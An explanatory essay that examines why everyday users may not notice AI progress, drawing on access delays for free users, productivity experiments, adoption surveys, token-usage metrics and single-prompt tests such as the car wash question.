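Some models are not available to the general public when their developers announce them. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned wider access over the following days. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes how Google first released that model to trusted "cyber defenders", people who protect computer systems from attack. Attackers can also use a model that is good at finding security holes, and giving defenders early access presumably lets them close some of those holes first.

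Both delays were short for paying users. Google opened Argon to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers on October 13, about two weeks after unveiling it (*Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026). By September 9, ChatGPT's voice feature could use Astra for users whose plans included it.

Scores and news stories can describe AI systems that readers can't yet try. Someone who hears that a new model has set a record and opens a free assistant to check is testing a different model. Some achievements also depend on a company's own systems and computing power. People who read in September that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem couldn't put their own questions to the system that solved it. If developers keep their best models for themselves or chosen partners for longer, the public will learn less from published results about the products they can use.

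### Is it a delay or a lasting difference?

Free users may get the same AI as everyone else, only later, or they may never catch up. The record so far is mixed. GPT-5 reached free users on launch day, with a cap, though the full reasoning features took a few days longer. OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024, but a router began automatically sending free users' questions to a reasoning model only about eleven months later. GPT-6 Astra has been out for three months and is not in the free chat. Free users had some access to Gemini 3.1 Pro in April but lost it in October.

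Access to a particular model matters less to a user than the delay, L, before their default model is as good as the best one used to be. If the free model in December is as good as the best model was in June, L is six months.

A constant delay can't explain why people notice no progress. Someone who is always six months behind still sees improvements arrive at the same pace as everyone else. Progress slows for them only when the delay grows. Suppose the delay, L, was zero in August 2025, when GPT-5 reached everyone, and had grown to eight months (an invented figure) by December 2026. Over those sixteen months, a free user would have gotten only eight months' worth of improvement, so AI would have seemed to advance at half speed. The changes OpenAI and Google made between August and October 2026 would have had this kind of effect on anyone who had previously stayed within the free limits.

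Companies have a lasting reason to give free users a cheaper model and less reasoning. Every answer uses computing time, and free users pay nothing, although OpenAI now shows advertisements on the free plan in some countries. But cheap models improve as well. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents that November model as frontier-level intelligence for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost, and *Gemini 4 Neon explained* (Ellis, 2026) counts it as one of three models Google released within a month. If cheap models keep improving, any given ability will become cheap enough to give away, while the newest abilities will still require a subscription. Free users would then get each ability late and always be behind the best models, by an amount that depends on how fast those models are improving at the time.

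Measuring L would require testing the free default as people get it, at its ordinary effort level, against older frontier models on everyday tasks. Launch scores don't provide this comparison. OpenAI ran its GPT-5 evaluations at high reasoning effort, which it noted was the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience.

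## Do people get better results when they are given a better model?

People usually finish sooner with a better model, but the work they produce is not always better. The best evidence comes from experiments in which chance, rather than a person's subscription or enthusiasm, determined which model they got. The results fit a rough formula:

result = model × how the person asks × how the person uses the answer

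A stronger model directly raises only the model factor. If someone leaves the most important detail out of a request, or rewrites a good answer badly, less of the improvement reaches the final result. The factors also affect one another, because people may write different requests to a new model or trust its answers more, which can add to the gain or cancel it.

### Faster work, but not always better work

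Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments that address the question directly. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract. Merali randomly assigned each person to work without AI or with one of 13 models. The models ranged from Llama-2, from 2023, to GPT-5, according to Merali's summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 if an experienced professional graded the result at least 5 out of 7.

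Having any AI model made a large difference. People with a model earned 81% more per minute before bonuses than people without one, and their average grade was 3.91, compared with 3.32. Which model they had mattered less. For each year of progress in the models, people took about 8% less time, or two minutes on a 25-minute task. The yearly saving was about 11% on analysis and writing, but only about 5% on tasks that required several steps in other software, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Two minutes per task adds up for a consulting firm, but someone who writes one report a week could overlook it.

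In Merali's study, better models did not noticeably improve the quality of people's work. On the analysis and writing tasks, people averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whether they had an early model or one of the best. Yet when the models did these tasks alone, graded by the same experts, their scores rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The best models scored above 6.

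People did better than a weak model would have done alone, but worse than a strong one would have. With a model that would have scored 3.5 alone, people got a grade of 4.3, so in the formula, the way they asked for and used its help multiplied its score by about 1.2. With a model that would have scored 6 alone, they also got 4.3, so the multiplier was only about 0.7.

Merali thinks people can improve a draft only if it is slightly better than their own work, and that they bring anything much better down toward their own level. But Merali adds that the experiment provides little evidence about the cause. Incomplete requests may have contributed, because the models working alone received the whole task as a prompt, whereas participants wrote their own requests and may have passed on only part of it. Laziness seems a less likely cause, because anyone who pasted the whole task into one of the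 best models and submitted the answer would probably have earned the bonus. The participants may not have realized this, since a person whose own work would score 3.5 has no obvious way to recognize work that would score 6.

The flat trend in quality is also less certain than it looks. Participants were split into 14 groups, with perhaps 40 people per model, so a modest upward trend could have gone undetected. Participants also worked in a plain chat window without tools, so the results may understate what recent models add.

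Quality did rise in an earlier experiment of the same design. Merali (2024), in a paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had 300 professional translators turn short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. For every tenfold increase in a model's training compute, the translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points out of 7. Each tenfold increase took about 15 months at the rate Merali uses in the later paper. Time fell by 21.1% per tenfold increase for translators who had been slow on a first text without AI, compared with 4.9% for those who had been fast.

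The two experiments' results may differ because it is easy both to ask a model for a translation and to use its answer. The text contains nearly everything the model needs, and a translator can check the answer against the original line by line. A consultant has to explain a situation and then judge a report with no original to compare it with. Merali didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, it matters for everyday use, because someone who wants advice about a job offer is in a position more like the consultant's.

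People's results can also stop improving while their opinion of the model continues to rise. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), participants looked for information with assistants that search a set of documents before they answer. The assistants ran on models with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Participants did significantly better with the middle model than with the smallest, but the largest brought no further significant improvement. They still rated the largest highest for helpfulness, usability and reliability. At every size, people working with the assistant also outperformed the assistant alone, so people don't make a strong model's results worse in every kind of task, as Merali found they can.

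Trust may be part of the reason. Qi (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, argues that when people overrate an AI system, the combined performance of person and system can fall as the system gets larger. When people underrate it, their results still improve, but much more slowly than the system does. Merali's participants seem closer to the second group, since they changed answers they should have kept, though the quality of their results did not improve at all.

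### How much of the gain depends on asking differently

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that separated the effect of a better model from the effect of better prompts. In December 2023, the researchers had 1,893 people try to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. Each person had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. They used DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt first, and weren't told which system they had. Software then measured how closely each image resembled the target.

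People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by about 0.19 standard deviations, a small but clear difference. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and they more often built on their previous attempt. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the total gain. The rest came from the prompts people wrote after seeing what DALL-E 3 could do. Those prompts had no detectable benefit when run through DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only with the more capable model.

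Jahani and colleagues describe the process with a formula for the quality of the result, which runs from 0 to 1:

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capacity, s is the person's skill at prompting, and x is the effort they put in. The three are multiplied together, so even an excellent model produces nothing for someone who makes no effort. Each extra unit of effort also adds less quality than the one before. If the person keeps adding effort until another unit would improve quality by less than k, the smallest gain they consider worthwhile, the quality they reach is 1 − k/(θs).

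Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 0.1 and a new model doubles capacity from 0.4 to 0.8. The result improves from 0.50 to 0.75 for a person with a skill of 0.5, and from 0.75 to about 0.88 for an expert with a skill of 1, so the less skilled person gains twice as much. In the experiment, people who performed poorly also gained more from the new model, as did Merali's slower translators. People at all levels of performance gained from adapting their prompts, which they did by trial and error within a single session, without training.

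When GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts, 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage disappeared, because the rewriting often added unnecessary details or changed what the person meant. Automatic rewriting might please someone who wants any attractive picture of a harbor, but it frustrates someone who has a particular harbor in mind.

Everyday users rarely work under the conditions of this experiment. The participants had the target in front of them, had to keep trying, and could win a bonus that tripled their pay. Someone who asks for a birthday toast has no target to compare it with and may accept the first version that is good enough. If they never adapt to a new model, they may get only about half of the possible gain. That estimate comes from one pair of image generators and may be quite different for text.

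### Habits form within a few conversations

Chat logs suggest that most people soon stop trying new ways of asking. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examines the opening messages of 139,535 conversations by 7,955 users in the WildChat collection (April 2023 to May 2024). It separates what each person wanted from the wording around the request, such as "please", "can you" or "help me".

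Users kept making new kinds of requests, about two for every three conversations, but their phrasing changed much less. After about five conversations, the average long-term user had settled on two to four ways of wording a request and rarely added another. Different users' styles also did not become more alike, though one might expect them to if everyone were gradually learning what works best.

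Early wording also tended to last. People who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Some people are more polite than others, but early wording still predicted later wording after the researchers allowed for such differences. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish causes from logs like these. They suggest that early wording lasts because a chatbot gives a passable answer to almost any request, so users get no sign that a different request would have produced a better answer.

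A new model seems to loosen these habits for a while. WildChat's website offered GPT-3.5 from the start and fully added GPT-4 in October 2023, and 246 users had more than three conversations with each. The messages that opened their last few GPT-3.5 conversations were worded almost alike, but those that opened their first few GPT-4 conversations differed from them about as much as a newcomer's early messages differ from one another.

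Zhu and colleagues measured changes in how people worded their prompts, not whether the new wording got better answers. The 246 users had also chosen GPT-4 through a separate entrance on the site, so they knew they had something new and were probably curious about it. A free user whose assistant switches models in the background may not know that anything has changed. Jahani's participants adapted without knowing which model they had, but they could see after each attempt how far they were from the target. Everyday users who don't know that the model has changed and don't see what it could now do have little reason to ask differently.

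### Time saved and time that people think they saved

People need time to read, check and often repair an AI's answer, and they are poor at estimating how much. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and completed 246 of them. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI, mostly Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

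Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. Their forecasts for individual tasks matched the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6, so they misjudged the effect of AI rather than time in general.

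Screen recordings show that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some also said that working with AI took less effort. Work that takes less effort may feel shorter than it is, though the trial didn't test this.

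The trial compared AI with no AI, not a better model with a worse one, and it tested AI in a difficult setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers knew them well enough to need less help. Becker and colleagues note that AI could well speed up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new programmers took an estimated 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group.

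METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. More programmers now refused to do half of their work without AI, although METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put some people off. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

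At face value, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster is much larger than the 8% a year that Merali measured. But better models don't explain all of it, because over the same period many programmers also changed how they used AI and began handing whole tasks to agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive data display much faster than usual, even though the display hardly matters to the project.

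METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Among seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, METR could compare two claims with published work and judged both exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may also lean toward enthusiasts. Separately, METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that Claude Code had cut the time seven of its technical staff needed by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used it, but the analyst considered the true gain in productivity substantially lower.

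The programmers in the first trial thought AI had saved them time when it hadn't. That error runs in the opposite direction from the complaint that AI hasn't improved, so the trial doesn't explain why everyday users fail to notice progress. But it shows that people can be wrong about whether they saved any time at all, even when they are professionals who keep records of their hours. Someone who uses an assistant to plan meals has much less evidence to judge by.

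### When a better model helps without any change by the user

A better model helps by itself when the request already contains what the model needs and the person can use the answer as it is. This is true when someone pastes in a letter in a foreign language and asks what it says, or asks why a spreadsheet formula gives an error. The person may still not notice the improvement. If the old model sometimes got a date in the letter wrong and the reader had no way of knowing, they won't notice when the new model gets it right.

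People gain less from a better model when their prompt leaves out much of what matters to them. Someone who asks for a plan for a week in Portugal might not mention their toddler, their budget or their fear of driving on mountain roads. A stronger model may then produce an itinerary that is better for the average traveler but no better for this one. People also gain less when they have firm ideas about the result and rewrite most of it, or when they keep giving the model only small pieces of work because an older model failed at larger ones.

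One reply is that newer models infer what people want, so users have less need to learn how to ask. The replayed prompts in Jahani's experiment partly support this, since DALL-E 3 produced better images from the same prompts. The evidence on text is weaker. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, built a test from 12,000 WildChat conversations. From people's follow-up messages, they extracted 34,876 things that users had wanted but had not gotten from the first answer. Of the six models they tested, GPT-4o met these wishes best, with an average score of 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when models could guess up to ten wishes from the opening request alone, the best covered only a limited part of what users wanted, which averaged about three wishes per conversation.

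GPT-4o dates from 2024, the other five models were small, and none of the six is the default in ChatGPT or Gemini today. The test used conversations in which the user asked for something more, so it leaves out people who were happy with the first answer. GPT-4o also did the scoring, though its scores agreed substantially with those of human raters on a sample. The result shows that inferring what people wanted was hard for models of that generation, but it is weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Sol does it.

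Li and colleagues also found that developers can improve this ability. They built a small addition called LENS, which infers what the user probably expects and passes that to the main model. With LENS, answers met users' expectations better across all the models they tried, and users didn't have to do anything differently.

Careful users may still gain more from a better model than careless users, since the strong models' lead in RUT-Bench shrank when users left out essential details. Models also can't infer every detail. A model can infer that a tenant wants a polite letter to the landlord, but not that the landlord is the tenant's uncle. That fact has to come from the tenant, perhaps in answer to a question from the model, or from an earlier conversation that the product has saved.

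## What do adoption figures tell us about everyday use?

Adoption figures show that many people use AI and that those who keep using it tend to use it more over time. They are weak evidence that the answers have improved, because people also use an assistant more when they think of new things to ask, when an employer pays for it, or when it appears inside an app they already open.

Much of the confusion comes from treating three quantities as one: how many people use AI, how often they use it, and how demanding the tasks they give it are. For example, someone who asks for synonyms all day uses AI more often than someone who asks it once a year to go through a pension contract, but for less demanding work.

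### How many people use AI

In February 2026, 49% of US adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew changed its question between the surveys. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had ever used one. In 2026 it reported the share who "ever use" them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back should have answered yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the new wording, if anything, understates the growth.

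The 49% figure for chatbot use also leaves out people who encounter AI only in other products. In the same survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% of adults read them without using a chatbot.

Companies' own user counts have the opposite problem. They can overstate the number of users because they count accounts and devices. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues expect their total to exceed the number of people, because one person may have two accounts or use ChatGPT logged out on both a phone and a laptop. Meta's reported billion monthly users of Meta AI are even harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) notes that Meta has put the assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, so some of those users may have triggered it once by accident.

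### Why surveys of AI at work disagree

Surveys of AI use at work differ far more from one another than surveys of the public do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three from late 2025. The Census Bureau asks businesses, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty asks executives. The Real-Time Population Survey, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, asks individuals about generative AI, which produces text or images. The table also includes the Census Bureau's rate from just before it changed its question, taken from the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by Bick, Blandin, Deming and two colleagues.

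| Survey, late 2025 | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | About 10% |
| Census Bureau, new question | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who did so at least once last week | 35% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who did so daily last week | 12% |
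| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm has adopted AI | 78% |

All of these figures could be accurate. The jump from 10% to about 17% happened almost at once, in November 2025, because the Census Bureau changed its question from whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". A company that used AI to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales and 21% for production.

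Wording probably accounts for more than that one jump. The St. Louis Fed economists used European data and American figures from early 2025 to predict that the broader question would give a figure of 34% in the United States, but the result was half that. They suspect that the European survey picks up more use because it lists eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition, while the American one asks a single general question with a few examples. A manager who forgets that the customer phone line uses speech recognition may remember when it appears in a list.

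The reference period matters just as much. Among the same workers, the rate was 41% for any use, 35% for use in the past week and 12% for daily use. Similar results can also look contradictory when they describe different base populations. Another survey that Allen cites found that 33% of workers who used generative AI in December 2025 did so daily. A third of the 41% who use it is about 13% of all workers, close to the 12% above. A Gallup survey from mid-2025 put daily use at 8% of workers, which may reflect its earlier date as well as its wording.

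Most of the gap between 18% and 78%, however, comes from counting firms in one case and workers in the other. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only about 27% of workers. Those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%. Suppose, with invented adoption rates, that 17% of small firms, 40% of medium-sized firms and 90% of large firms use AI. Then:

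share of firms using AI = 0.95 × 17% + 0.041 × 40% + 0.009 × 90% ≈ 19%

share of workers at those firms = 0.266 × 17% + 0.173 × 40% + 0.562 × 90% ≈ 62%

If half of the workers at those firms use AI themselves, a survey of workers would give an adoption rate of 31%. The same economy can therefore produce rates of 19%, 31% and 62%, even when every respondent answers correctly.

People also give wrong answers. About a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Allen suspects that executives may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, and that staff may have hidden theirs when companies still worried about security. The more serious problem for measuring experience is that "adopter" includes both light and heavy users. TechInformed reports that nearly 60% of American firms using AI in at least one business function use it in only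 one to three. The 41% of workers likewise includes both people who draft every report with AI and people who tried it on a single email.

### How often people use it

US adults use chatbots much more regularly than they did in 2023. *Tracking Chat-Based AI Tool Adoption, Uses, and Experiences* reports that 18% of 9,936 US adults surveyed in October 2023 had used a chatbot. Only 22% of those users, or about 4% of all adults, did so at least once a week, and two-thirds of users gave curiosity as a reason. By February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 24% of adults used chatbots every day, including 12% who used them several times a day and 4% "almost constantly". The two surveys asked different questions, but the wording is very unlikely to explain an increase from 4% weekly to 24% daily.

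Recent changes in use are harder to measure, because people estimate their own habits badly and small changes to a question can change the result. In Epoch AI's polling with the research firm Blue Rose Research, the share of US registered voters who said they used AI tools at least once or twice a week barely changed between June and November 2025, from 36.5% to 38.9%. Yet in the same article, 59.8% of men and 54.4% of women had used at least one AI tool in the past week. Asking about particular products probably reminds people of uses they overlook when asked about their habits.

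Companies can count activity directly instead of relying on users' memories, but they have to choose what to count. Epoch AI found that visits to ChatGPT's website grew by about half in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled. Part of this gap is probably because many people had moved to the phone app, which the website figures leave out. ChatGPT users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November, up about 6% since March, and Gemini users spent 11 minutes, up about 120%. Time spent in the app is also ambiguous, because a user who gets a correct answer on the first attempt spends less time there.

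Logs can also suggest a different conclusion from surveys. Many surveys find that senior staff use AI more than junior staff. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports the opposite from the company's own records: six months after an organization adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than executives. Both findings could be true if a larger share of executives use AI but each sends fewer messages. Message counts also don't measure importance, since one question about a merger may matter more than twenty requests to fix a slide.

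### Does more use mean that the product improved?

The best evidence on frequency of use comes from the records behind *How People Use ChatGPT*. The study grouped people by the quarter they signed up and tracked daily messages per weekly active user (someone who used ChatGPT at least once that week). People who signed up earlier sent more messages, and the average rose over time in every group. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the rise to more capable models and to users slowly discovering new uses for what the models could already do.

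If adoption were rising mainly because models had improved, people would be responding to better models even when they tell pollsters that little has changed. But adoption could also rise for several other reasons.

The average number of messages per user may have risen partly because casual users left, since it covers only people who were active that week. Imagine 50 people who send two messages a day and 50 who send ten, for an average of six. If half of the light users leave, the average rises to 7.3, although nobody is sending more. But this can't be the whole explanation, because dropouts can't raise the total number of messages, and the total from the earliest group of users also grew. It fell somewhat during 2023, began to rise in late 2024, and by September 2025 was higher than ever.

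Learning is a more serious alternative explanation. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that recent newcomers sent 50% more messages six months after signing up than in their first weeks. This is consistent with people learning to use ChatGPT, but its models also changed during those six months.

Timing can help separate the effect of users' learning from that of product improvements. Learning should depend on how long someone has had an account, so groups that joined at different times should speed up at different times, whereas a product improvement should affect everyone on the same date. Orland (2025), in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, noticed that long-standing users' message rates rose in two bursts, from September to December 2024 and from April to June 2025, with a plateau after each. TechSpot described the same pattern as long flat periods that ended only with a new feature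 or upgrade. Steady learning wouldn't produce these bursts, so something that changed on particular dates must have contributed.

Something other than a better model may have caused these bursts. Orland points out that they coincided with the launches of the reasoning models o1 and o3 and their smaller versions. But very few people used a reasoning model on a given day before August 2025, so these models can hardly have raised the average much by themselves. Image generation is a more likely cause of the spring burst. ChatGPT gained new image tools around April 2025, and the share of messages about images and other media spiked and then stayed well above its earlier level. The tools improved the product by giving people something new to do, but that isn't evidence that requests for advice got better answers.

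The school calendar may also matter, since adults under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults, and a tenth of all messages asked for tutoring or teaching. Student use could explain the growth in autumn and the flat summer, but not the plateau between January and April. The published lines are also 90-day averages, which makes it hard to date any change exactly.

Another weakness of message counts is that failures can raise them. Someone who has to ask three times for a usable letter sends three messages, while a better model might need only one. Epoch AI adds that a change in a model's personality can lead to more messages per session. An assistant that ends each reply by offering further help will get more messages, whether or not that help is useful.

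### Are heavy users cutting back?

A survey published in July 2026 seems to contradict this growth. Nield (2026), in *Has the AI novelty worn off?*, reported on TechRadar that heavy daily use had fallen by 31% in a year, according to a survey by the site's publisher, Future. An alternative headline for the same article applies the 31% figure to people who are giving up AI for human interaction, which is a different claim. Neither headline defines heavy use.

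Even a correct figure could mean several things. Suppose 40 of every 100 adults use AI, and 10 of those 40 are heavy users. A year later, 70 use it and 12 are heavy users. The number of heavy users has risen, but their share of all users has fallen from 25% to about 17%, a relative drop of 31%. New users can't lower the share this way in ChatGPT's records, because those compare people who signed up at the same time.

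A real decline is also possible. The records in *How People Use ChatGPT* end in September 2025, and OpenAI's figures from June 2026 cover only people who joined recently, so neither rules out that long-standing users cut back during 2026. If they did, poor answers need not be the reason. The article mentions worries about privacy and becoming too dependent on AI, and someone worried about dependence may cut back because the assistant works well. The message records are more reliable than one undefined survey figure for the period they cover, but whether use declined during most of 2026 remains an open question.

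### How deeply people use it

Usage depth is the hardest of the three to measure, and the best-known figures come from OpenAI. Its January 2026 report found that a Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile of usage used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median Plus subscriber. Per message, the heavier user used almost three times as many. The rest of the gap, a factor of a little over two, must come largely from sending more messages, which is a difference in frequency rather than depth.

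The same report repeats a finding that among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly, 14% had never used reasoning, 19% had never used data analysis, and 12% had never used search. These figures are better evidence of underuse than the sevenfold gap, since it is hard to believe that an office worker with regular access never had a question that called for a web search. But they don't show how many people use these features regularly, because someone who used reasoning once, perhaps by accident, counts among the other 86%.

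In August 2026 OpenAI published a second comparison, between companies. *Enterprise signals* ranks OpenAI's business customers each month by output tokens (the text the models generate) per active user. It calls the top 10% "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms". Frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many in June.

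OpenAI describes this as a widening gap, with the leading firms pulling away. But it re-ranks firms every month, so the top firms in June may not be the same ones as in January. Ranking firms by token use also guarantees some gap in token use, so only the gap's growth is informative. Agents account for at least part of that growth. By June, Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers generated in Codex and ChatGPT combined. An agent that searches files, edits them and checks the result can generate far more text than a chat.

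A small number of people can therefore change a company's figure. Suppose two firms each have 100 active users, and an ordinary chat user generates 10,000 tokens a week. In one firm, ten people also each run an agent that generates 500,000 tokens a week. That firm averages 60,000 tokens per user, six times the other's figure, even though 90 of its 100 users use AI exactly as the other firm's users do. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's breakdown by industry is consistent with this effect. The gap is widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times.

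### Why tokens are a poor measure

Token counts measure how much text a model produced, and much of that depends on the product's default settings rather than the user. This makes them a poor measure of how sophisticated someone's use is. A user's count would fall if a new model reached the same answer with half the reasoning, and rise if an agent spent an hour on the wrong approach.

Token use can also grow much faster than the benefit people get from it. According to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), businesses sent eight times as many ChatGPT messages as a year earlier, while reasoning tokens per organization grew 320-fold in OpenAI's programming interface, which companies use to build the models into their own software. The two figures cover different products, so their ratio means little, but the growth in tokens is far larger than any growth in what companies got done.

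Paying customers may not resemble everyone else, either. In the January report, Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning per Plus subscriber, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI reasonably explains that $20 a month is a larger share of income there, so the people who pay it are probably unusually keen. The same caution applies to any claim about ordinary users that is based on data from subscribers.

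OpenAI acknowledges in *Enterprise signals* that a short response can be highly valuable and a long one may add little, but it still uses the measure. heise online objected that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI. The January report leads into a program of partnerships with governments, and the August announcement advises business leaders on how to close the gap and offers customers a comparison with the frontier firms. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but only OpenAI has the records, and it chose which ratio to put in the headline.

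OpenAI's companion paper, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), linked ChatGPT Enterprise records to the financial accounts of American public companies. After adjusting for size, industry and other differences, it found no meaningful association between output tokens per employee and revenue per employee. The paper did not test whether heavy token use improves companies' results, which would mean comparing those results before and after.

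Critics cited this result, and they were partly right. In the Fortune article *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, Forlini (2026) wrote that companies still don't know whether AI pays for itself, and noted that OpenAI paid two of the paper's five authors, both academics, as contractors. But the revenue figures date from before the companies began using ChatGPT, as a correction to the article states. The result therefore shows that companies with higher revenue per employee did not go on to use more tokens per employee. It can't show whether using more tokens raised revenue.

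The paper's result about timing is more useful. Companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 generated about four times as many tokens by March 2026, and growth sped up in early 2026 at the same time for companies that had joined at different times. As with the consumer accounts, this suggests that something besides ordinary learning changed for all customers at once. Token use could have grown because the models became more useful, because they began to write more, or both.

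### What use can reveal about experience

Adoption data can rule out extreme claims. The earliest ChatGPT users were sending more messages than ever in 2025, which would not have happened if most people had found it worthless after a few tries. The figures also show who is in a position to notice progress. About half of US adults don't use chatbots and another quarter use them several times a week or less, so a national poll on whether AI has improved mostly collects the views of people with little or no recent experience of it.

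Among regular users, though, use and experience can change independently. A tenant has only so many letters to write to a landlord, even if a model writes them perfectly. Use may also rise while people's opinion of the technology worsens. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. That question is about society rather than the quality of the answers people receive, but the results suggest that higher adoption doesn't necessarily mean greater approval.

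## What can a single prompt, or one person's experience, show about progress?

Usage data can't show whether answers have improved, so people often judge by trying a question themselves or reading about one somebody else tried. A single question can prove that a model sometimes fails at a task, or that it sometimes succeeds, but it can't show how often. For most everyday tasks, progress means that the model succeeds more often.

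### The car wash question

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The post spread quickly and drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). According to IBM, most reactions on social media came from skeptics, who took the answers as proof that AI isn't very intelligent, or from defenders, who blamed the user for writing an unclear question.

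Felix Wunderlich works with Opper, a start-up that gives software access to many different models. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes putting the question to 53 models with a forced choice between "drive" and "walk". On a single try, 11 models chose "drive". Ten more tries for each model gave these results:

| Right answers in ten tries | Number of models | Examples |
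|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5 (8), GPT-5 (7) |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5 (5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

This question alone ranks models in a way that few people would on a broader set of tasks. GPT-5 answered it correctly seven times out of ten and its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did, which would suggest that OpenAI's models got worse. Google's small, cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite also did better than the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

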